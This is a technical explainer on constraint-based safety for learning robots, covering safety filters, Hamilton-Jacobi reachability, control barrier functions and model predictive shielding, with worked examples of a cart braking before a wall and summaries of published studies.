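# Constraint-based safety in robot learning: safety filters, reachability analysis and collaborative-robot standards

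## Safety as a constraint on a robot's actions

In constraint-based safety, engineers specify outcomes that must never happen, such as a collision or a fall, and build a run-time mechanism that keeps the robot away from them whatever its controller commands. Robotics researchers call this mechanism a safety filter. It sits between the controller and the motors, checks each command, and changes any that would make a forbidden outcome unavoidable. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) call this arrangement run time assurance. They write that engineers can verify a simple filter more easily than a complicated controller, and need not repeat the work each time the controller changes. The approach therefore suits controllers that learn, since learning changes them continually.

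### Why a learning robot needs protection

Many robots acquire skills by reinforcement learning. A program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts its policy (the rule that picks an action in each situation) to make well-rewarded actions more likely. To find better actions, it must explore, which in practice means adding randomness to what the robot does. A bad trial in simulation does no damage, but simulators never match the real machine exactly, so roboticists often want to continue training on hardware, where a random action can break things.

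Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, studied failures that require a person to step in, such as a robot arm smashing a glass or knocking an object out of its reach. They added a component that predicts such failures a few steps ahead and a separate recovery policy that takes over when one is predicted. This cut failures by 73.1% on average across three real-world tasks. Failures can be more serious for larger robots. A full-scale humanoid weighs 30 to 80 kg, and Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeFall*, note that a single uncontrolled fall can leave it inoperable.

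Protection can also be physical. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Trains Robot*, hung a 3.4 kg humanoid from an industrial robot arm by four elastic ropes while it practised walking on a treadmill, and lowered the arm as the humanoid improved. Twenty minutes of practice roughly doubled its walking speed. A safety filter provides similar protection in software, and it can stay in place after training ends. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, ask for guarantees both during learning, when hardware failures are costly, and for the finished controller, because certification depends on them.

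### A cart and a wall

A cart rolling towards a wall is enough to introduce the vocabulary. Its *state* is the set of quantities that suffice to predict how it will move next, in this case its distance from the wall and its speed. The *control input*, or action, is what the controller can set at each step: an acceleration anywhere between 2 m/s² forwards and 2 m/s² of braking. A *disturbance* is anything else that affects the motion, such as a slope in the floor or a worn brake pad. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, also count errors in the engineer's own model as disturbance. They write the motion as

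x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), d(k)),

where x is the state, u the control input, d the disturbance and k the number of the time step. The *task policy* is the controller that pursues the job, say delivering parcels to a shelf on the wall as fast as possible. Nobody assumes that it is safe. The *failure set* contains the states that the cart must never enter, here every state in which it has reached the wall.

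A robot that is outside the failure set now may still be unable to avoid entering it later. A cart at speed v that brakes at 2 m/s² travels v²/4 metres before it stops, so at 2 m/s it needs 1 m. If it is 0.8 m from the wall at that speed, it has not crashed yet, but no control input can prevent a crash. Even under full braking, it will hit the wall at about 0.9 m/s. At the same distance and 1.5 m/s, it would need only 0.56 m and could still stop. The boundary between safe and unsafe states therefore depends on speed as well as position.

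The *safe set* contains the states from which some policy can avoid the failure set forever. For the cart moving towards the wall, these are the states in which the distance is at least v²/4. Hobbs and colleagues use the same example with a car that can brake at one unit of acceleration, and they mark a band of "inevitable collision" states between the safe states and the collisions. Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, in *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, see this band as the main difficulty of the subject. A driver who holds the wrong steering angle for a fraction of a second on a bend may still be on the road but in a state from which leaving it is certain, so a filter that waited for the violation itself would always act too late.

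Humanoids also have a band of this kind outside the safe set, where a fall is unavoidable and the robot can only limit the damage. Meng and colleagues trained a small neural network to recognise when a humanoid has reached this point. A second policy then takes over and positions the limbs for a less damaging landing, which lowered the peak contact force by 68.3% in their tests.

Some safe set is usually easy to find. A robot parked in a static room is safe for as long as it stays parked, but Hsu and colleagues note that customers may return a robot that does nothing. They also describe prototype self-driving cars that could not find a safe gap on a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead. Engineers want the largest safe set, which contains every state from which the robot can stay safe. For the cart, a one-line calculation from school physics gives this set. For most robots,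 finding it takes heavy computation, which the next section describes.

### The three parts of a safety filter

Hsu and colleagues show that very different filters have the same three parts. A *monitor* checks whether a proposed action is acceptable. A *fallback policy* is a controller designed only to keep the robot safe, which for the cart means full braking. An *intervention* rule determines what the motors receive when the monitor rejects an action.

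At each control step, the task policy reads the state and proposes an action. The monitor uses the state and the proposed action to check whether the fallback policy could still keep the robot safe after that action. If it could, the action goes to the motors unchanged. Otherwise, the intervention rule substitutes another action.

Suppose the cart's filter runs ten times a second. The cart is 1.25 m from the wall, moving toward it at 2 m/s, and the task policy proposes holding that speed. One step later the cart would be 1.05 m from the wall and would need 1 m to stop, so the monitor approves. At the next step the task policy makes the same proposal, which would put the cart at 0.85 m with 1 m still needed, so the monitor rejects it. The simplest intervention hands control to the fallback policy. Full braking for one step brings the cart to 0.86 m at 1.8 m/s, where it needs 0.81 m to stop.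 A gentler rule picks the acceptable action closest to the proposal, which here is braking at about 1.5 m/s².

If the fallback policy can keep the robot safe at the start, and the filter allows only actions after which the policy can still do so, then the policy can keep the robot safe at every later step, though the filter may never use it.

This scheme does not depend on what proposes the actions, so the unreliable controller can be a human. Hobbs and colleagues recount that in May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and the F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, a filter installed on the jets less than two years earlier, detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up.

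### The perfect filter

Hsu and colleagues state that an ideal safety filter does not reduce the best performance a robot can safely achieve, even though it overrides the task controller at times. This filter, which robotics researchers call perfect or least-restrictive, uses the largest safe set. In every state inside that set, it allows each action that keeps the robot inside, whatever the disturbance does within its bounds, and replaces only the others. It keeps the robot safe for all time. The best result that any task policy can achieve with the filter, while ignoring safety, equals the best result that any safe policy could achieve without it.

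A policy that always stays safe never tries to leave the largest safe set, so the filter never changes its actions or its performance. The best safe policy therefore remains available with the filter in place. Any policy combined with the filter is also safe, so it cannot outperform the best safe policy.

The construction also does not refer to the task. It uses the robot's dynamics, the bounds on the disturbance and the failure set, so the same filter works for a cart that delivers parcels and a cart that sweeps the floor. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to learning. It proves that a reinforcement-learning method that converges on ordinary problems also converges when a perfect filter is applied, and that the policy it finds, run through the same filter, approaches the best safe performance. The proof assumes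 that every training episode starts inside the safe set and that the dynamics do not change over time.

The proposition compares the best achievable results, and a particular task policy may do much worse. A parcel cart whose policy ignores the filter and always commands full speed will lurch between acceleration and braking near the wall. *FAITH* (2026), which develops learned filters for systems with many state variables, found that task performance fell when the policy was not trained through the filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a study of robots in competitive games, likewise treats using the same filter in training and deployment as critical, because the task policy then learns to avoid needless overrides.

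A more serious limit, which Hsu and colleagues concede, is that the perfect filter cannot be computed for most robots of practical interest. Engineers instead use a smaller safe set or an approximate one. A smaller set forbids some safe actions, which can reduce performance, while an approximate set may allow some unsafe ones. Wabersich and colleagues start from a different ideal, a filter that changes the controller's commands as little as possible over the whole future. This would require knowing the future commands, and a human operator's next request cannot be known in advance, so practical filters decide step by step. The proposition is best treated as a standard for judging these practical filters. If a filter reduces performance even with a well-trained task policy, the loss comes from the approximations and not from filtering itself.

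### Robust and probabilistic guarantees

Suppose the cart's brakes, which have worked perfectly so far, instead deliver anything between 1.5 and 2 m/s², depending on wear. Under a *robust* guarantee, the cart stays safe for every sequence of disturbances within the stated bounds. The filter must therefore assume the weakest braking, which increases the stopping distance at 2 m/s from 1 m to 1.33 m and shrinks the safe set. Wider bounds cover more disturbances but leave the robot less room to work in.

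A *probabilistic* guarantee uses a statistical description of the disturbance to limit the chance of ever entering the failure set to at most some small number δ. Failures remain possible even when every assumption holds. Some methods limit the chance of failure at each step instead of over the whole run, so the total risk can grow with the length of the run. At ten steps a second, a one-in-a-million chance per step adds up to about 3.5% over an hour if the steps are independent.

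Hsu and colleagues consider probabilistic guarantees adequate for a robot vacuum cleaner, where an occasional bump is tolerable, but are wary of them for cars. Many dangerous events on the road are individually very rare, so a system can fail at one of them every time and still look safe on average. Where regulators accept probabilities, the limits can be strict. Hobbs and colleagues cite commercial aviation's threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure, which is about one in a billion flight hours.

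Brunke and colleagues add a weaker level, at which the designer encourages safety by subtracting a penalty from the reward or by capping the expected number of violations. Much of the research on safe reinforcement learning works at this level. Oh and colleagues object that a cap on an average still permits rare catastrophes. For instance, a cap of 0.01 crashes per run allows the cart to hit the wall once in every hundred runs on average.

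### The operational design domain

Hsu and colleagues argue that a safety guarantee states the conditions under which a particular system will not fail in a particular way. They say critics often misread such guarantees as promises of absolute safety, which no machine can deliver. Developers of self-driving cars call the conditions for a guarantee the *operational design domain*, which may cover the roads a car can use, the time of day and the traffic around it. The cart's domain might specify a level, dry floor, a load below 50 kg, brakes that deliver at least 1.5 m/s², and a wall that does not move. The guarantee no longer applies if one of these conditions is not met, for example if the floor is wet.

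This seems to answer the charge of absolutism, but it moves the difficulty to choosing bounds that hold in the real world and noticing when the robot has left its domain. People are the hardest part of the environment to bound. If the designer assumes that a pedestrian might do anything, the robot may find no safe way forward and freeze. Assuming that pedestrians behave sensibly leaves a guarantee that fails when one of them doesn't.

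### Origins

The mathematics of robust safety analysis began with military pursuit problems. Rufus Isaacs joined the RAND Corporation, a research organisation then working for the US Air Force, in 1948. According to MacTutor's biography *Rufus Philip Isaacs*, researchers there were asking how a missile should chase an aircraft, and Isaacs realised that they could not answer this without also asking how the aircraft should best evade. One of his model problems had a driver trying to run down a pedestrian in an empty parking lot. Breitner's *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games* dates the first report, *Games of Pursuit*, to November 1951 and notes that the theory stayed in internal RAND papers until Isaacs's book appeared in 1965. Robust safety analysis uses the same two roles, with the controller as the evader, steering the system away from the failure set, and the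 disturbance as the pursuer.

An early civilian use of the theory was keeping aircraft apart. Tomlin, Pappas and Sastry published a study of conflict resolution in air traffic in 1998, which *Avoiding Deadlocks Is Not Enough* (2024) cites among earlier work on keeping vehicles apart. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) explains the basic case, which involves two aircraft. One is the controlled system, the other is treated as the disturbance, and failure means coming within the five miles that US aviation rules prescribe. The analysis finds every state from which the second aircraft could force a violation whatever the first does. Engineers have since applied the method to automatic landing and aerial refuelling.

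Safety standards for industrial machines take a separate approach that relies more on prescribed protective functions than on games. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a paper on the run-time control of AI-driven robots, lists run-time monitoring, an emergency stop and human override among the requirements of robot standards. The standards for robots that work beside people still depend on how much distance a moving machine needs to stop, as in the cart example.

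## Computing the safe set with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

A one-line formula from school physics gives the cart's largest safe set. No such formula exists for a drone in wind or a car in traffic, so engineers compute the set numerically, usually with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. The method is named after a type of differential equation that William Rowan Hamilton and Carl Jacobi developed for mechanics in the nineteenth century. It produces the largest safe set and a fallback policy that keeps the system safe from every state in that set. But the computation grows so quickly with the number of state variables that engineers can rarely apply the method directly to systems with more than six.

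### From capture to closest approach

The method starts from Isaacs's pursuit game, with the controller as the evader and the disturbance as the pursuer. The game is hard to compute with in this form because it has only two outcomes. If a program tries a braking strategy and the cart crashes, the crash alone does not show whether the strategy fell short by a centimetre or a metre.

Isaacs got around this by changing the payoff. As Hsu and colleagues recount, he called contests with a plain winner "games of kind" and contests over a continuous quantity "games of degree", and showed how to convert the first into the second. In a pursuit game, the question of whether the pursuer catches the evader becomes one of how close the pursuer gets. The pursuer tries to minimise the closest distance over the whole chase, and the evader tries to maximise it. If that distance falls below the capture radius,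 the pursuer has also won the original game. The best strategies for the new game are also optimal for the original.

For a robot, a *margin function* g(x) replaces the distance between the players. It is usually the distance from the state x to the edge of the failure set, with a minus sign for states inside the set. For the cart, g is the distance s to the wall. Another continuous function with the same signs would give the same safe set, though perhaps a different fallback policy.

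The *safety value function* V(x) is the smallest safety margin the system will ever have, starting from state x, under the best possible control and the worst possible disturbance. A controller can guarantee safety from x exactly when V(x) ≥ 0, so computing V gives the largest safe set, which consists of all such states.

### The Isaacs recursion

In discrete time, the value function obeys a rule that Hsu and colleagues call the Isaacs equation:

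V_k(x) = min{ g(x), max_u min_d V_{k+1}(f(x, u, d)) }, with V_H(x) = g(x).

Here k is the time step and H is the last step in the calculation. V_k(x) is the smallest margin between steps k and H for a system in state x at step k. The next state is f(x, u, d), so V_{k+1}(f(x, u, d)) is the smallest margin from the next step onwards. The controller picks the input u that makes this value as large as possible, and the disturbance d makes it as small as possible. The outer minimum compares the result with the present margin g(x), because the smallest margin occurs either now or later. At step H no later steps remain, so the value equals the present margin.

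The order of "max" and "min" matters. In the order written, the controller commits to an input first, and the disturbance then takes the worst value for that input. Bansal and colleagues explain that a guarantee has to cover every disturbance that could occur, including the one that happens to be worst for the chosen input, even though the wind doesn't react to the controller's choice.

The reverse order would let the controller see the disturbance before acting. For example, when a robot and a person approach each other in a narrow corridor, each can step left or right. If the robot steps first, the person may step to the same side and block it. A robot that could see the person's step in advance would always find the free side, so the calculation would wrongly classify the situation as safe. For the cart, both orders give the same result because the effects of braking and pushing add up.

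### Working backwards on a grid

A computer cannot store V for infinitely many states, so the program lays a grid over the state space and stores one value per grid point. It starts at the last time step by setting the value at every point to g(x), then moves back one step. At each point, it tries the available inputs and, for each input, the possible disturbances, and computes the state one step later. That state usually falls between grid points, so the program estimates its value from the neighbouring ones. For each input, it keeps the worst value over the disturbances. It then takes the best of these over the inputs and stores the smaller of that value and g(x).

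The program repeats the sweep until the values stop changing, which typically happens after finitely many steps, according to Hsu and colleagues. V then no longer depends on k and covers all future time.

The cart from the first section, which is 0.8 m from the wall at 2 m/s and cannot stop in time, shows how the value settles as time steps are added. Each step here is half a second, and there is no disturbance. With no steps left, the value is the present margin, 0.8. With one step left, the best input is full braking, which brings the cart to 0.05 m from the wall at 1 m/s, so the value drops to 0.05. A calculation that stopped here, half a second ahead, would wrongly classify the cart as safe. With two steps left, the cart brakes to a standstill 0.2 m past the wall (the equations of motion contain no wall to stop it), and the value becomes −0.2. Further steps don't change the value because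 the cart is at rest.

### The cart's value function

For the cart, the recursion has an exact solution. No input keeps the cart further from the wall than full braking, so its closest approach is the present distance minus the stopping distance:

V = s − v²/4, for v ≥ 0.

If the cart is rolling away from the wall, the closest approach is now and V = s.

We now add a disturbance, a push of up to 0.5 m/s² in either direction, about what a floor sloping at three degrees would produce. The worst case is a constant push towards the wall. It leaves 1.5 m/s² of net braking, as the worn brakes did in the first section, so the stopping distance is v²/3 and V = s − v²/3.

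Without the disturbance, a cart 1.2 m from the wall and moving towards it at 2 m/s has V = 1.2 − 1 = +0.2, so it is safe and can stop with 20 cm to spare. Assuming the disturbance, the same cart in the same state has V = 1.2 − 1.33 = −0.13, so the state is unsafe.

### The equation in continuous time

Real machines move continuously. As the time step shrinks to zero, the recursion turns into a differential equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality:

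min{ g(x) − V(x, t), ∂V/∂t + max_u min_d ∇V · f(x, u, d) } = 0, with V(x, T) = g(x).

In this version, f is the rate at which the state changes, T is the end of the horizon, and the gradient ∇V describes how V varies with each state variable. The dot product ∇V · f is the rate at which V changes because the system is moving. Once V has converged, ∂V/∂t is zero.

At every state, the equation requires either that V = g, which means the closest approach is happening now, or that V stays constant when both sides play optimally, because their play leads to a closest approach that still lies ahead. The cart's formula, V = s − v²/3, satisfies the second condition. The distance s shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at rate u + d, so V changes at rate −v − (2v/3)(u + d). With full braking (u = −2) and the worst push (d = +0.5), this rate is −v + v = 0.

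The solution need not be smooth. When a robot heads straight for a pillar, a hard left turn and a hard right turn may be equally good, and V has a kink there, where its gradient is not well defined. Mathematicians use a weaker notion, the *viscosity solution*, which permits kinks and still identifies the value of the game. Wabersich and colleagues point out that the settled equation can also have more than one solution. For example, a constant lower than every margin satisfies it, although it would classify every state as unsafe. Starting from V = g and working back over a long enough finite horizon avoids such false solutions.

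### Backward reachable sets and tubes

Much of the literature describes the unsafe states instead of the safe ones. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) describes the *backward reachable tube* of a failure set as the states from which the system cannot avoid entering that set "within some time horizon", even with the best control against an adversarial disturbance. These are the states where V is negative. For the undisturbed cart, the tube consists of every state in which the cart is moving towards the wall with less than v²/4 metres left, plus the crashed states.

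A *backward reachable set* contains only the states from which the system is in the failure set at exactly the end of the horizon. Suppose a truck can no longer stop and will be on a railway crossing in two seconds but clear of it at three seconds. Its current state belongs to the three-second tube but not to the three-second set. Safety requires the tube because a collision at any time within the horizon is a failure. The outer minimum with g(x) makes the recursion compute the tube. Without it, the recursion would consider only final states and compute the set.

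The backward reachable tube grows as the horizon lengthens, and the set of states outside it shrinks towards the largest safe set. For many systems, the tube soon stops growing. An undisturbed cart limited to 2 m/s can always halt within one second, so a longer horizon adds no unsafe states.

### The switching filter

With V stored in memory, a safety filter takes two lines:

1. If min_d V(f(x, u_task, d)) ≥ 0, send the task policy's action u_task to the motors.
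2. Otherwise, apply the action u that makes min_d V(f(x, u, d)) as large as possible.

The first line is the monitor, and the second is the fallback policy.

The recursion guarantees that the fallback works. V(x) is never larger than the best worst-case value at the next step. If V(x) is at least 0, some action therefore keeps it at least 0 at the next step for any disturbance within its bounds. The same argument applies at every later step.

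The filter is also least-restrictive. It rejects an action only when some permitted disturbance would carry the system to a state with negative V, where no controller can rule out failure. Any filter with the same guarantee must reject that action too.

### Chatter at the boundary

The filter passes the task policy's commands through unchanged until the last possible moment, then overrides them completely. When the task policy keeps steering towards the boundary of the safe set, the motor commands alternate rapidly between the policy's and the filter's, an effect called chatter.

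Suppose the cart's filter allows for a push of 0.5 m/s², but the floor is level and no push comes. The filter runs ten times a second, and the task policy always outputs a command to hold the current speed. From 1.6 m and 2 m/s, the commands over the next second are brake, hold, brake, brake, hold, brake, brake, hold, brake, hold, so the cart switches between full braking and no braking seven times. Each braking step goes better than the worst case, so the value rises and the filter returns control to the task policy. Holding speed for one step uses up that gain, and the filter brakes again.

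The fallback makes the switching harsher because it tends to run the motors at their limits. In the cart's equation, the rate of change of V is a linear function of u, so its maximum always lies at one end of the permitted range. The same holds for many robots whose inputs enter the equations of motion linearly.

Wabersich and colleagues observed chatter in simulations of an inverted pendulum, a rod balancing on a motorised pivot, with a controller that deliberately pushed it towards its limits. The reachability filter chattered less than a simpler switching filter, which had a smaller safe set, because the pendulum reached the boundary of the larger set less often. Keeping the fallback on for a minimum time after each intervention can reduce chatter, but if that time is too long, the task controller hardly gets to act. The next section covers gentler filters, which start correcting before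 the system reaches the boundary.

A second practical problem is that the filter can switch too late. The continuous-time guarantee assumes that the filter can act at any instant, but a real filter acts at intervals and reads V from a finite grid. In *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) simulated a blimp that clipped the edges of obstacles because the filter sometimes switched only after V had turned negative. They recommend intervening while V is still slightly positive.

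They then tested this on a real robot, a wheeled TurtleBot 4 driving at 0.3 m/s through a field of obstacles. Its state has three variables, two for position and one for heading. The grid had 101 × 281 × 181 points (about 5.1 million), spaced 2 cm and 2 degrees apart. The tube stopped growing after a horizon of one second. The task controller steered for the goal and ignored the obstacles, and the filter intervened when V fell to 0.05. The robot reached its goal without a collision, but the switching filter made it take the sharpest possible turn at each intervention, which used a lot of control effort. The test also assumed that the robot knew its position perfectly.

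### The curse of dimensionality

Three state variables are enough for a slow wheeled robot, but most robots need more. The number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of variables, a problem Richard Bellman named the curse of dimensionality. With 100 points per variable, two variables make 10⁴ cells, three make 10⁶ and six make 10¹². At four bytes per cell, the table takes up 40 kilobytes for two variables and 4 terabytes for six. The program must also solve a small game in every cell at every time step.

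Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six continuous state variables. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a dissertation, puts it at roughly five or six and adds that even small problems take seconds to minutes to solve. Engineers therefore usually compute V once, before the robot starts work, and the filter only looks up values at run time. The stored table is valid only for the dynamics, obstacles and disturbance bounds assumed in the computation.

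Faster hardware has begun to loosen this restriction for small systems. In *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) rewrote the grid calculation for a graphics processor and solved a standard three-variable pursuit problem in 9 milliseconds, fast enough to recompute the tube about a hundred times a second. A four-variable problem took 16 milliseconds with 31 points per variable, but 0.22 seconds with 51, which is too slow for most control loops. They write that the exponential growth is unchanged: "we only move the constants". In their demonstration, they used the solver to choose which drone to send from a simulated firefighting fleet. They say the most direct test of their proposal would be to use the recomputed tube as a safety filter in conditions that change during the mission.

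*Decomposition* addresses the growth itself by splitting a large system into small ones. If the equations for a drone's ten state variables separate into two groups of four and one group of two, the three small grids need about 200 million cells in total, compared with 10²⁰ for the full grid. Bansal and colleagues report that for some systems, decomposition gives the exact answer orders of magnitude faster, even when the pieces share variables and inputs. Researchers have used it to compute reachable sets for a six-variable quadrotor avoiding an obstacle and a ten-variable one flying to a target.

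When the equations do not separate cleanly, engineers can treat a variable that links two pieces as a disturbance. The controller of each piece must then cope with every value that variable might take, including combinations that never occur. The result is still safe, but the computed safe set is smaller than it could be.

*Warm starts* save time when conditions change, because the program starts from a value function it has already computed for a similar problem instead of from g. If the cart's expected push rises from 0 to 0.5 m/s², the old solution s − v²/4 is much closer to the new one, s − v²/3, than the plain distance s is. A warm start therefore needs fewer sweeps, but every sweep still visits the whole grid, so it does not by itself make a ten-variable problem feasible.

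Another option is to plan with a simple model and bound its error. In FaSTrack, a method that Bansal and colleagues describe, a fast planner finds a path for a simplified robot. A reachability calculation done in advance bounds how far the real robot can stray from any such path, and the planner keeps at least that distance from obstacles. Its developers demonstrated it on a ten-variable quadrotor model following a path through three-dimensional space. When none of these methods is practical, researchers train neural networks to approximate V, but this loses the grid's accuracy guarantees. A later section covers this approach.

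### When the disturbance bound is wrong

The safety guarantee from V depends on the bound on d. If the engineer assumes no push, the filter uses V = s − v²/4, so at 2 m/s it lets the cart come within 1 m of the wall before it brakes. But if the floor slopes and accelerates the cart towards the wall at a constant 0.5 m/s², the cart needs 1.33 m to stop. It hits the wall at 1 m/s, even though the computation was correct and the filter worked as designed.

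If the engineer instead allows for a push of 1 m/s², the guarantee holds, but the filter starts braking 2 m from the wall at that speed, although 1.33 m would be enough. As the assumed push approaches the brakes' maximum deceleration of 2 m/s², the computed stopping distance grows without limit. Beyond that, the assumed push could drive even a parked cart into the wall, so the filter has no safe states to keep the cart in.

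The form of the bound on the disturbance matters as well as its size. The standard method limits the disturbance at each instant, so it must allow for the strongest gust blowing forever. *LEAP-CBF* (2026) instead limits the total effort of the disturbance over time, which permits short, strong gusts but not endless ones. When the real disturbance comes in short bursts, the standard filter intervenes more than necessary. The cart would also benefit from a limit on total effort if its only disturbance were an occasional bump. A push of 1 m/s² that lasts a tenth of a second adds only 0.1 m/s to its speed, far less than the constant push the standard filter has to allow for would add.

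Planning for the worst case is safe only when the true conditions fall within the assumed range. Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, tested this with tyre grip, using a neural approximation of V that takes the assumed grip as an input. In simulation, the filter had to keep a car on a track while a badly tuned controller commanded too much speed. They ran 30 trials for each of 81 combinations of true and assumed grip. With the correct grip, the car never left the track, and errors of about 0.1 in the friction coefficient did no harm. At a true coefficient of 0.92, the car left the track in 43% of trials when the assumed value was 0.2 too high and in 40% when it was 0.2 too low.

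The first failure occurred because the filter assumed more grip than the tyres had. The second, in which it assumed too little, is less expected, because in the cart example a larger assumed push only made the filter more cautious. A larger disturbance bound still includes the smaller disturbances, but a single wrong value for grip excludes the true one, so the fallback is designed for a car that handles differently from the real one. On slippery surfaces, overestimating grip was much worse than underestimating it. At a true grip of 0.72, overestimating by 0.2 led to violations in 73% of trials, compared with 17% for underestimating by the same amount.

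A range of possible grip values is closer to a true disturbance bound. When the filter used the lowest value of V over grips within 10% of its estimate, the car never left the track in any trial on unfamiliar tracks, and it drove about 3% slower than when the filter was given the exact grip. A later section describes how engineers can narrow this range with measurements from the robot itself.

Sahin and colleagues then installed the filter in a full-size electric car and asked a professional driver to try to leave the track. The filter kept the car on the track in every session, at accelerations of up to about 1 g, including runs that assumed a grip between 0.80 and 1.00 when the actual grip was 0.92. They did not test the larger errors in assumed grip at which the simulated car had begun to fail.

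## Barrier functions and predictive filters

For systems too large for a grid, engineers can use control barrier functions, which describe a smaller safe set with a formula and limit how fast the robot may approach its edge. A predictive filter can instead simulate ahead from the robot's current state at each control step and check that the robot still has a safe way out.

### Limiting the approach to the edge

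A *control barrier function* h(x) is positive inside the chosen safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. By Nagumo's 1942 theorem, a system stays in such a set exactly when h is not decreasing anywhere on the edge. A filter that enforces only this condition does nothing until the robot reaches the edge and then has to act abruptly. Some early barrier methods did not let h decrease anywhere in the set, so a cart could never reduce its spare distance.

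Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, instead let h fall at a rate that shrinks with h itself:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

The engineer chooses α, which must be an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = h. A cart with a 2 m margin may then lose it at up to 2 m/s, and a cart with a 10 cm margin at up to 0.1 m/s. Even if the margin always falls as fast as the rule permits, it decays exponentially and never reaches zero.

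### The nearest allowed action

In many robots, the inputs enter the equations of motion linearly, so the rate of change of the state is f(x) + g(x)u. The barrier condition is then linear in u as well, and the filter can solve a small optimisation problem at every control step:

minimise ½‖u − u_task‖² over u in U, subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

U contains the inputs that the motors can deliver. Problems that minimise a squared distance under linear constraints are *quadratic programs*, which standard software solves quickly. The solution is the task policy's action if it meets the condition, and otherwise the nearest action that does.

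For the cart, h = s − v²/4 is the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. If a is the acceleration towards the wall, then dh/dt = −v − (v/2)a. With α(h) = h and v = 2 m/s, the condition becomes −2 − a ≥ −(s − 1), or

a ≤ s − 3.

At 4 m from the wall, the limit is 1 m/s², so a request to accelerate at 1 m/s² passes unchanged. At 3 m, the cart may hold its speed but not increase it. At 1.5 m, the limit is −1.5 m/s², so the filter replaces the same request with braking at 1.5 m/s². At 1 m, where h reaches zero, the filter allows only full braking.

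The switching filter from the previous section would still pass the request at 1.5 m and then brake fully near the last possible moment. The barrier filter starts earlier and brakes more gently. If the cart arrives at 3 m with a speed of 2 m/s and the task policy keeps commanding a constant speed, the braking builds up gradually and peaks at about 1 m/s², half the brakes' maximum. The drawback is that the cart approaches the wall slowly. At 10 cm from the wall it moves at about 0.1 m/s, although it could still stop from 0.63 m/s.

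A steeper α delays the braking. With α(h) = 5h, the cart can hold 2 m/s until it is 1.4 m from the wall, and an even steeper α makes the filter behave much like the switching filter. The control rate limits how steep α can be. Hsu and colleagues show that α(h) must stay below h/Δt, where Δt is the length of a control step, because otherwise the cart could use up more than the remaining margin in a single step. For a filter that runs ten times a second, the slope of α must be less than 10.

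*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) tested safety filters on a camera-guided robot policy that was safe in 41% of trials without a filter. When the best barrier filter intervened, its gradual corrections changed the policy's action by 45% less on average than the corresponding switching filter did.

If the cart is subject to a bounded disturbance, the condition becomes stricter because it must hold in the worst case. If a push can accelerate the cart by up to 0.5 m/s², the barrier function becomes s − v²/3, and the braking required at a distance of 1.5 m and a speed of 2 m/s rises from 1.5 to about 1.9 m/s².

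Some disturbances, such as the error in a robot's estimate of its own position, have no firm bound. Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, note that no controller can keep the system in the safe set forever under such disturbances. They require a discrete-time version of the barrier condition to hold with probability at least 1 − δ at each step, so the system stays safe for H steps with probability at least (1 − δ)^H.

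### Finding a valid barrier function

The guarantee holds only if every state in the chosen set has at least one input, within the motors' limits, that meets the condition. Many natural candidates for h fail this test. The distance h = s fails for the cart because its rate of change is −v whatever the controller does. The rule "stay half a second away", h = s − v/2, also fails. Its rate of change does depend on the acceleration, but at 3 m/s the rule allows a distance of 1.5 m, and the cart needs 2.25 m to stop.

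Ames and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they simulated adaptive cruise control. Their first barrier function kept the car at least 1.8 seconds behind the vehicle ahead, but it ignored typical comfort limits on acceleration and braking, and the car exceeded them. They then built two functions that include the braking limit, a simple, cautious one and a more complicated one with a larger safe set. For lane keeping, they subtracted the distance needed to stop the sideways drift from the distance left to the edge of the lane, which gives a function of the same form as the cart's.

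There is no general method for constructing barrier functions for complicated robots. Researchers have derived barrier functions by hand, searched for them among polynomials and learned them from demonstrations, but Hsu and colleagues observe that the more general methods scale less well.

The safety value function V is a valid barrier function wherever it is differentiable. Inside the largest safe set, the best input keeps dV/dt at or above zero, and therefore at or above −α(V), even against the worst disturbance. The cart's h is its value function without disturbance. An engineer who has already computed V can keep the largest safe set and replace the abrupt switch with gradual braking. This does not help with systems that are too large to compute V on a grid.

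### Model predictive shielding

Simulating ahead requires no formula for the safe set. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, assumes an accurate model of the robot, a fallback policy and a small set of states in which the fallback is known to keep the robot safe for ever. For the cart, these can be the states in which it is parked clear of the wall. At each control step, the filter does the following:

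1. It simulates the task policy's action for one step.
2. From the resulting state, it simulates the fallback policy for up to N steps.
3. If the simulated robot reaches the known safe set without first entering the failure set, the filter sends the task action to the motors.
4. If the simulated robot fails or runs out of steps, the filter applies the fallback policy's action instead.

A state is recoverable if the fallback can bring the robot safely from it into the known safe set within N steps. The filter passes a task action only if the next state is recoverable. Otherwise, the fallback moves the robot one step along its path to the known safe set, or keeps it there if it is already there. The next state is recoverable in each case, so by the same recursive argument as in the first section, the robot never leaves the recoverable states.

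The number of simulated steps affects performance but not safety. The cart needs one second of braking to stop from 2 m/s. A filter that simulates only half a second would reject any action that takes the cart above 1 m/s, even with the wall 100 m away, because it could not confirm that the cart would stop.
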